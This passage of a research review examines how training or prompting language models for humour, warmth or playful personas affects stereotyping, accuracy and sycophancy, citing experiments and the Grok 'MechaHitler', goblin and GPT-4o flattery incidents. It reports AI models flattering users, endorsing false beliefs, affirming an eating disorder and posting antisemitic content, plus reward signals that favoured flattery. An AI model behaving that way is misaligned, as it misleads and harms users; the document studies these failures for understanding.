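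The human evidence is therefore suggestive for stereotypes but almost worthless for toxicity. Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that requests for humour make text more insulting, because they compared each text with a version written without the request.

### Does it help to ask for inoffensive jokes?

A model might include stereotypes because it treats a request for humour as permission to offend. If so, withdrawing the permission should remove most of them. Dogra and colleagues tried this with the prompt "Complete the joke without being offensive".

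| Model | Quality | Ordinary prompt | "Without being offensive" | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | Stereotyped | 60.9% | 51.6% | 15% |
| Ministral 8B | Stereotyped | 60.9% | 43.9% | 28% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Toxic | 48.2% | 46.3% | 4% |
| Ministral 8B | Toxic | 27.1% | 26.1% | 4% |

The instruction removed more than a quarter of Ministral's stereotyped jokes, so at least some of the stereotyping was easy to separate from the joking. The rest may be separable too, since many stereotypes, such as the absent-minded professor, are not especially offensive, and a model could use them while still following the instruction. A prompt that asked for no stereotypes would have tested this more directly.

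The toxicity results are stranger, because toxicity hardly changed even though it is closer to what most people mean by offensive. Dogra and colleagues infer that, for many setups, the models have no likely punchline that is both funny and harmless. There may be a simpler explanation in how the jokes were tested. The researchers filtered the setups for stereotypes but apparently not for toxicity, and the raters scored the setup and punchline together. If a setup already contains swearing or violence, the joke may count as toxic however gently it ends. Scoring the punchlines alone would show how much of the toxicity came from the models.

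The comparison also leaves out how funny the jokes were. Cho and colleagues found that telling a model to avoid a side effect weakened the requested style, and the same may have happened here. If the inoffensive jokes were just as funny, that would be good evidence that the models didn't need stereotypes to be funny. If they weren't funny, the humour may have depended on stereotypes, or the models may simply be bad at other kinds of joke.

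### Humour in generated images

Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) found a similar effect in pictures, and their results give a better idea of what training can change. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, the study began when the researchers noticed that asking for a "funnier" picture could turn a white man driving a car into an obese man in oversized glasses. They then had ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E illustrate 150 descriptions of human activities and make each picture funnier, repeating the process to produce 600 images.

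The funnier pictures contained more people who were old, had high body weight or had poor eyesight, often as caricatures. But they contained fewer members of racial and gender minorities, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Saumure attributes this to companies working hard to remove bias about race and gender while paying less attention to age, weight and disability.

If that's right, developers can break the link between humour and a particular target, which suggests that the link is learned, but they would have to do this one target at a time. However, a system that leaves a group out of funny pictures hasn't necessarily learned to joke about that group kindly, and the study covered only one system. The shift also seemed to arise mainly in DALL-E rather than in the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it, so it may be weak evidence of how language models interpret "funnier".

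Newer language models have learned some social rules about jokes. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the identities of the people in requests for jokes and found that models refused up to 67.5% more often when the speaker belonged to a privileged group. Such models take into account who might be hurt, although they may apply the rule crudely.

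### Can cruelty make a joke funnier?

Whether training could remove all the cruelty without losing any of the humour depends partly on what makes a joke funny, and philosophers disagree about this. Comic moralists think moral flaws make a joke less funny, and comic immoralists think they make it funnier. Each view has a strong form, that this always happens, and a weak form, that it sometimes does (Sharadin 2017, *In Defense of Comic Pluralism*). Sharadin accepts both weak forms, which are compatible.

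In *Just Joking*, Gaut (1998) defends a version of moralism in which a bad attitude always counts against a joke's humour, though a clever enough joke may still be funny. One objection is that some jokes seem to work because they are vicious. Gaut's examples include the British politician Denis Healey, who compared an attack by his opponent Geoffrey Howe to "being savaged by a dead sheep". Gaut replies that the remark is funny because it is accurate. Howe's attack was feeble, and Howe was tough enough to take the reply. If it had deeply wounded him, it would have been cruel and, in Gaut's view, less funny.

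This accounts for Healey's joke well, but people also laugh at jokes that are plainly unjust. Gaut answers that "funny" means deserving amusement, not causing it. By that definition, the sight of animals tearing slaves apart wasn't funny, even if it amused the Romans.

Immoralists, who think a moral flaw can make a joke funnier, have to explain how, which is harder than explaining how disgust might spoil one. Sharadin suggests that we sometimes laugh at a joke and then realize we shouldn't have. Amusement and disapproval are incongruous, and because incongruity can amuse people, the clash can make the joke funnier. One might object that we are then laughing at our own embarrassment rather than the joke. Sharadin replies that some jokes are designed to produce this clash, so it is part of how they work. A defender of strong immoralism quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Should I Be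 Laughing* (2023) goes further, and thinks that moral defects might always make jokes funnier.

Moralists often commit what Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy when they conclude that something isn't funny because it would be wrong to be amused by it. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a racist joke may give us reasons to be amused and also moral reasons not to be. The moral reasons don't cancel the humour, just as the expense of a meal doesn't change how it tastes.

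### What would each side make of the joke scores?

Gaut could accept all of Dogra and colleagues' numbers, because upvotes record what amused people on Reddit, which on his view doesn't determine what was funny. He could add that the high-scoring stereotyped jokes might have scored well because of good puns and would be better without the stereotypes. An immoralist would welcome the higher scores, but they are weak evidence for immoralism, because a correlation doesn't show whether the jokes did well because of their stereotypes or despite them.

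Gaut's distinction between what amuses people and what deserves to amuse them weakens his own side's case when the aim is to predict what a model will do. Models learn the former, because they learn from what people wrote and rewarded. Even if cruelty never makes a joke better, a model trained on the jokes of people who enjoy cruelty will learn to supply it. The evidence that a short instruction or a developer's attention can reduce some stereotypes fits this explanation, and the joke data can be explained without the stronger claim that humour needs a victim.

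It is less clear whether a model's joke can be racist in Gaut's sense, since he says a joke shows a racist attitude only if the teller really has one. But he also lets us judge a joke by the speaker we would reasonably imagine if we didn't know who told it. By that standard, a joke based on a stereotype can be as bad from a chatbot as from a person.

D'Arms and Jacobson's argument matters most for scoring. A developer who dislikes a cruel joke may mark it down as unfunny. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, this makes the humour score less accurate without making the moral judgment any clearer. It would be better to score funniness and harm separately and reject harmful jokes even when they are very funny. Dogra and colleagues make a similar recommendation on engineering grounds, because a system that maximizes funniness alone has nothing to stop it from choosing the harmful punchline.

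## Does training a model to sound warm make it less truthful?

Warmth is easier to test than humour. A kind reply doesn't obviously have to be false, since a doctor can give the same diagnosis gently or curtly, whereas some jokes may depend on demeaning someone. Researchers can also mark factual answers right or wrong, so the results depend less on a judge's idea of what counts as hateful or demeaning.

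The best controlled experiment so far appeared in Nature in April 2026. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, and all five made more mistakes. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that models they had trained on the same kind of conversations, without changing the tone, also got worse.

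### What happened to the warm models?

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, adding empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers told it to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and they checked 50 of the new replies against the originals. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the warm replies in two passes.

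To confirm that the tone had changed, the researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, to compare how probable each reply was after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". The fine-tuned models' replies scored as more friend-like, and human raters also found them warmer.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against those of human annotators.

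| Test | Subject | Rise in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as a relative might ask them | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests that invite conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warm training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. That is a large increase for models that originally made errors in 4% to 35% of cases, depending on the test. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. Those figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model, test and context.

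The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives some examples in its summary of the paper. When someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a myth. A warm model might instead call coughing an interesting response and add that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". The user hasn't claimed that coughing works, but the warm model responds as if calling it a myth would contradict the user's belief.

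### Do warm models agree with false beliefs?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for it by adding a wrong answer to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Stating a false belief in this way made the original models less accurate, but it reduced the warm models' accuracy more, leaving their error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

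The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

This pattern fits the researchers' original hypothesis that warm language in human writing tends to occur alongside a reluctance to contradict people. Many of us would soften the truth for a sad friend but find it easier to correct somebody who looks up to us. A model that learned warmth from such writing could have learned the reluctance too.

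### Was the warmth responsible?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the examples, so the researchers ran several checks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

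The most important check was a "cold" control, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

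This shows that the tone of the training replies matters, but not how much of the damage comes from warmth. Suppose that fine-tuning on these conversations adds $F$ points of error whatever the tone, warm wording adds $W$, and cold wording adds $C$. If the effects simply add up, the changes in the two kinds of model are:

$$\Delta_{warm} = F + W, \qquad \Delta_{cold} = F + C$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $W - C$, the difference that tone makes, but not $W$ itself. Perhaps $F$ and $C$ are close to zero and warmth causes all the damage. Or perhaps any training on these conversations makes the model about seven points worse, and cold wording offsets that loss by teaching the model to answer directly. Measuring $F$ would require training on the same replies with their tone unchanged, which Ibrahim and colleagues didn't do.

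### What happens without a change of tone?

Shi and colleagues ran this control. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used replies rewritten with the warm prompt from the Nature study. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on the three tests of factual knowledge that both studies used.

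| Model | Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | −2 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | −5 | −9 |
| Qwen3 8B | MedQA | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TruthfulQA | −3 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TriviaQA | −14 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | MedQA | −10 | −9 |

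The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so $F$ is about six and $W$ is about zero. If Shi and colleagues had trained only on warm replies, they would have seen a loss nearly as large as the one reported in Nature and might have blamed it on warmth.

They blame a shift in the data instead. ShareGPT consists of long, casual conversations, while the tests are single questions that require facts or reasoning. A model that learns to imitate the conversations may do worse on the tests, whatever tone it learns.

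### Why do the two controls disagree?

The cold control suggests that fine-tuning on ShareGPT does little harm on its own, while the control with original replies suggests it does a lot. Both could be right, because the training differed. The models in the Nature study went through 1,617 conversations twice, or 3,234 in all. Those in the reply went through 15,870 once, nearly five times as many, at twice the learning rate of Nature's open models. The learning rate sets how far each batch of examples moves the model.

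The maths results suggest that this heavier training did more general damage. DeepSeek-R1 lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones, whereas the warm models in the Nature study kept their GSM8K scores. If a data shift had caused most of the errors in the Nature study, those scores would probably have fallen too. DeepSeek-R1 may also have been unusually vulnerable, since it normally reasons at length before answering and the ShareGPT replies don't contain that kind of reasoning.

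Model size probably matters too. The only general loss in the Nature study was in Llama 8B, the model closest in size to those in the reply, and the researchers didn't run the cold control on it. So a data shift may explain much of the damage in small models but little in larger ones.

The question format could also hide an effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where a model only has to pick an option. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text, where a model can soften a correction or go along with a mistake. Both studies used free text for TriviaQA, but Shi and colleagues required an answer to match the key exactly, so a correct answer in chattier wording could count as wrong.

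Finally, the original replies aren't a perfect control for the warm ones. They came from an early version of ChatGPT, so imitating them could make a newer model worse. Another model rewrote them to produce the warm replies, and it may have tidied them up while changing the tone. A fairer comparison would have the same model rewrite every reply twice, once warmly and once plainly.

### Does it help to fit the tone to the task?

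Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that resembled the tests more closely, with 4,803 examples from ten sources. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the source: direct for maths, logic and law, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for people seeking emotional support.

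This training did far less damage. When models were trained to be uniformly warm, none of their scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA fell by more than 3 points. Models trained to fit their tone to the task scored slightly lower than the uniformly warm ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA. The small drops suggest that a warm manner doesn't make models forget facts.

The results for honesty were different. The researchers measured honesty with MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. One prompt, for example, is an instruction to write a persuasive article proving that nobody landed on the moon. (The Nature study's Disinfo test used prompts from the same collection.) The scores below are percentages, and a higher score means a more honest model.

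| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Tone fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Uniform warmth lowered the score in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. This counts against the claim that warmth isn't to blame, because Shi and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid a data shift. The result also fits the Nature study fairly well. The warm models seem to retain their knowledge but to be more likely to say what the user wants.

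But the comparison included no replies in an ordinary tone, so we again can't tell what training alone would have done. GPT-4o also wrote the replies from scratch instead of rewording a fixed answer, so it may have corrected a user in the firm reply and indulged the same user in the warm one. If so, the two sets taught different conduct as well as different tones. MASK scores are also unstable. Qwen3's score doubled from 31 to 63 after training on the original ShareGPT replies, and in that experiment all three models scored higher after training on warm replies than on the original ones. With only 125 prompts, a drop of 9 points could be due to chance, though Llama's drop of 23 is very unlikely to be.

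What held up in both experiments is that the fitted tone gave higher honesty scores than uniform warmth in every model.

### What does a warm system prompt do?

Testing warmth through prompts avoids the dispute, because prompting involves no training and so no shift in training data. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warm instructions in a system prompt, accuracy often fell, but by less than after fine-tuning and not in every model and test. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, and reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

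Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts of varying warmth on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The plainest told the model to be concise and avoid emotional language. The warmest, which they took from the Nature study, told it to talk like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the prompts.

| System prompt | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA |
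|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.3 | 55.0 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Lightly warm | 74.4 | 56.0 | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| Moderately warm | 73.7 | 53.0 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Extremely warm | 67.7 | 51.6 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Closest friend | 57.9 | 42.6 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 79.9 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 76.6 |

Mild warmth barely lowered scores. Extreme warmth lowered Llama's scores a great deal, but GPT-4o-mini's by only a point or two on these tests. The plain prompt also included an instruction to focus on accuracy, which the closest-friend prompt lacked, so that instruction rather than tone may explain some of the gap. Even so, Llama's losses are too large to ignore, and no data shift can account for them. But the closest-friend prompt raised Llama's maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a longer prompt led it to set out its reasoning.

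None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much. With the most effective one, which put accuracy first, it was still 89.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.2% for Llama, down from 93.1% and 96.3% with the plain prompt. The warm prompts didn't raise it, but it had little room to rise.

These percentages overstate how often the model defers to the user. The test describes a user with opinions on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Any answer that matches the user's opinion counts as sycophantic, even if the model would have given it anyway. On questions with two options, a model that ignored the user would still match about half the time. The Nature test used questions with known answers and compared replies with and without the user's false belief, so it is a better measure of whether warmth makes a model less truthful.

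### Are agreeable characters more sycophantic?

A company may ask a model to play a character rather than adopt a tone, and an agreeable character might also make the model less truthful. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* with 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen small models each played every persona. They answered a 40-item personality questionnaire in character, which gave the persona an agreeableness score, and replied to 4,950 opinions that ended with questions like "Don't you agree?"

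In nine of the thirteen models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is to be expected, because the questionnaire's measure of agreeableness included a preference for avoiding conflict. The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.48.

More surprisingly, all nine of those models were less sycophantic with a persona, on average, than with none. Llama agreed with 36% of opinions when it had no persona and an average of 5% when it had one. Giving a model a persona may therefore make it less sycophantic, even if nicer personas are more sycophantic than nasty ones. The method was crude, since it detected agreement by looking for keywords, and the opinions often had no right answer.

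### Can a model be kind without giving in?

Part of the apparent conflict between warmth and honesty may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. If a test counts any sympathy towards a mistaken user as a fault, warm models will fail it even when they correct the mistake. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose friends have just humiliated him for believing the Earth is flat. A good reply would say clearly that the Earth is round and be kind about the humiliation.

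The *FIGS* benchmark therefore gives two scores. One measures whether the model gives in to pressure or offers undeserved praise, and the other measures whether it acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances. Another model plays the user over five exchanges, pushing back and repeating requests. A third model judges the conversation, and it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

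The test covered eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, they were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, but seven of the eight were rarely cold. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first made every model much less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate, for example, fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

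A third prompt asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. In the four models the researchers tried it on, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more and made none of them colder. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than this one did, so some conflict between warmth and truthfulness remained. The researchers also wrote the third prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, and it might do less well elsewhere.

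Experiments on a model's internal activity gave similar results. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B, meaning they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Steering towards warmth raised its warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and left its sycophancy score at about 85, where it had little room to rise. Steering away from sycophancy cut that score to 46.0 but also lowered warmth to 26.5. Separating the two patterns mathematically and steering with both brought warmth back up to 43.0, with sycophancy at 51.5, so the two qualities were only partly separable in this model.

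Some of what looked like lost warmth may have been reduced agreement, since a model that hesitates to agree with anything will probably seem cold. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it 20% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

People don't need constant agreement to find a reply warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated the critical replies least warm, but warmth ratings didn't keep rising with more validation, except in conflicts in personal relationships, where they rose again for the most sycophantic replies.

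### How much of the harm comes from warmth itself?

Warm wording can make a model less accurate. The Nature study's warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, so a shift in subject matter can't explain why the warm ones made more errors. It also can't explain the losses from very warm prompts. The size of the effect is less certain. The 7.4-point average may include some damage that any fine-tuning on ShareGPT would cause, especially in the smallest model, and nobody has checked this by training the larger models on replies with an unchanged tone. The steady maths scores suggest that this damage was small in the larger models.

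The evidence also suggests that models can be warm without being less truthful. When Shi and colleagues prompted models for light or moderate warmth, accuracy stayed almost unchanged, and the combined prompt in *FIGS* made models firmer without making them colder. Training data can weaken the link too. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote ShareGPT conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the replies calmed them while staying warm. Models trained on these conversations became warmer than before and, in most cases, complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on ordinary warm replies. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth and compliance go together because they occur together in the data. If that's right, a model trained on enough examples of people being kind while disagreeing should learn to do the same.

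## What happened when companies gave deployed chatbots a bold or playful manner?

The experiments on wit and warmth compared models or prompts that differed as little as possible. But when companies update a product, they may edit the system prompt, retrain the model and change which sources it reads, all within a few days, and outsiders usually learn the details only if something goes wrong. Three such incidents led to unusually detailed explanations: Grok's antisemitic posts, the goblins in OpenAI's models, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

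### What did xAI tell Grok to do?

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. xAI wanted it to be funnier and less cautious than its rivals. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* quotes the launch announcement, which promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak". Until December 2024, users could also switch on a "Fun Mode" that, according to *Just Asking Questions* (2025), described itself as "edgy".

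On Sunday 6 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by Tuesday Grok was posting stereotypes about Jews and using the name of a robotic Hitler from a video game. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces some of the posts to a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok treated the surname as part of a pattern, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it chose Hitler. xAI deleted the new line that Tuesday and stopped Grok from posting text.

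When xAI apologised at the end of the week, it blamed different wording. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code change had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes, and named three lines as the culprits:

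- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

The restored text also told Grok to be "maximally based", according to Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology*. "Based" is internet slang that praises people for saying what they think without caring who objects. xAI did not list this phrase among the causes. But *No Grok No*, a commentary from the same week, quotes a post in which Grok called itself "engineered for maximum based output", so the phrase may well have affected what it wrote.

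### Was the offence hidden in the wording?

The first of xAI's three lines told the chatbot not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", so the chatbot was following instructions when it offended them. Since anyone reading the line could expect some rudeness, it is a poor example of an instruction with hidden effects. But the line did not ask the chatbot to praise Hitler, so the severity of the posts was still a side effect.

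The published line is a less explicit licence to offend. Taken literally, it permits only well-supported claims, which rules out the stereotypes Grok repeated. If the line contributed anyway, a likely reason is that people often use "politically incorrect" as a polite name for bigotry, and the model had learned the association. Similarly, Read thinks people of Musk's generation tend to use "funny" and "politically incorrect" interchangeably, so the plan for a funny chatbot got mixed up with the plan for a "based" one.

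"Keep it engaging" is the closest of the three lines to an ordinary style instruction, and many companies would put it in a prompt without concern. xAI said the three lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage users, sometimes by expressing unethical opinions. If that's right, a style instruction that looks harmless contributed to serious harm. But xAI published neither the test replies nor any counts from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether this line would have had any effect without the one about offence.

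The line about tone mixes style with content, because it also covered the "context" of a post. xAI said this led Grok to go along with whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech. Matching only the tone needn't have that result. In one exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public exchanges with Grok, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at the bot. Grok also swore, but it explained the movement factually, citing heat and muscle proteins, and told the user to chill.

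### Which change caused Grok's posts?

xAI's account is plausible, but several other things were happening at the same time. Before the company had revealed the older lines, Solomon Messing of New York University said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier cause than the published line. Musk had asked X users in June for politically incorrect facts to train Grok on. The replies, as Czopek found, included the false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. It isn't publicly known whether xAI had trained on any of this by July.

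According to *No Grok No*, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. This is the best evidence against a training explanation, because retraining should have affected both versions if they used the same model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because private users weren't asking their questions in a thread full of extremists. Read also mentions a suspicion that the public account was already running Grok 4, which xAI had not yet released.

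The restored lines may not explain all of the antisemitism either. *No Grok No* describes an exchange before the worst posts in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and that critics blame them for subversive themes. If that exchange also came before the code change, something else must have started the antisemitism. One observer quoted in *No Grok No* pointed to a larger edit of the prompt two days earlier, which had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results.

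The published line probably did affect Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put the same questions to Grok as xAI edited its prompts, and that by 11 July Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion. Moving to the right on taxes is different from praising Hitler, and xAI evidently didn't regard the phrase "politically incorrect" as the main problem. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI put the phrase back into the prompt after the incident, with a stricter demand for "empirical evidence".

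Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded Grok into worse statements, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

A week later the name "MechaHitler" reappeared for a reason unrelated to style. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about its own earlier posts. xAI gave this explanation in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks changes to system prompts.

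### How did a reward for playfulness spread goblins?

OpenAI's Nerdy personality had a much sillier side effect, which was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more often. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but this didn't seem urgent. By GPT-5.4, a few months later, the words were appearing so often that the company looked for a cause.

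The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to avoid self-seriousness. The published parts mention no creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of that gap could come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

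Answers that mentioned creatures received higher rewards in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is stronger evidence because OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, though the figure doesn't show how much higher the rewards were. Mentions of goblins grew by a similar proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, but they started lower without it, so they remained less common there.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

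1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often in its practice answers.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

Dogra and colleagues predicted this kind of loop for stereotyped jokes, and here a company found traces of one in its own training. The last two steps are the least certain. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of them. This is consistent with the loop, although the two models differed in other ways. Retraining GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples would show whether they caused the increase, but it would be expensive.

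OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins. It also published a command for users who wanted those mentions back.

Nothing here suggests that playfulness makes a model harmful. But if a reward for playfulness favoured jokes at somebody's expense, that habit could spread from one personality to the whole product in the same way. A company would probably test for insults sooner than for goblins, but it would have to check answers from every personality, not only the playful one.

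### Why did GPT-4o start flattering people?

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". The new model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating their hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

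At first, the system prompt seemed the obvious cause. Willison (2025) compared a leaked copy with its replacement. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one asked it to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, seemed to confirm that the prompt was the cause when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later said that the phrase about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

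A phrase that was in the prompt both before and after the update can't, by itself, explain why the model changed, but it could have made the problem worse. If retraining made the model more eager to please, "match the user's vibe" might have led it to agree with users, where the same phrase had made the older model chatty. Testing this would require running both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

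OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem mainly to training. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

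A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training adds up two scores, each with a weight:

$$R = w_1 R_{main} + w_2 R_{thumbs}$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $R_{main}$ is the score from the main signal and $R_{thumbs}$ is the score from users' feedback. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.25$, the honest answer scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825. If $w_2$ rises to 0.75, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.275 to 1.175. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own. Training can reward flattery without anyone asking for it or using a style word, because people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them.

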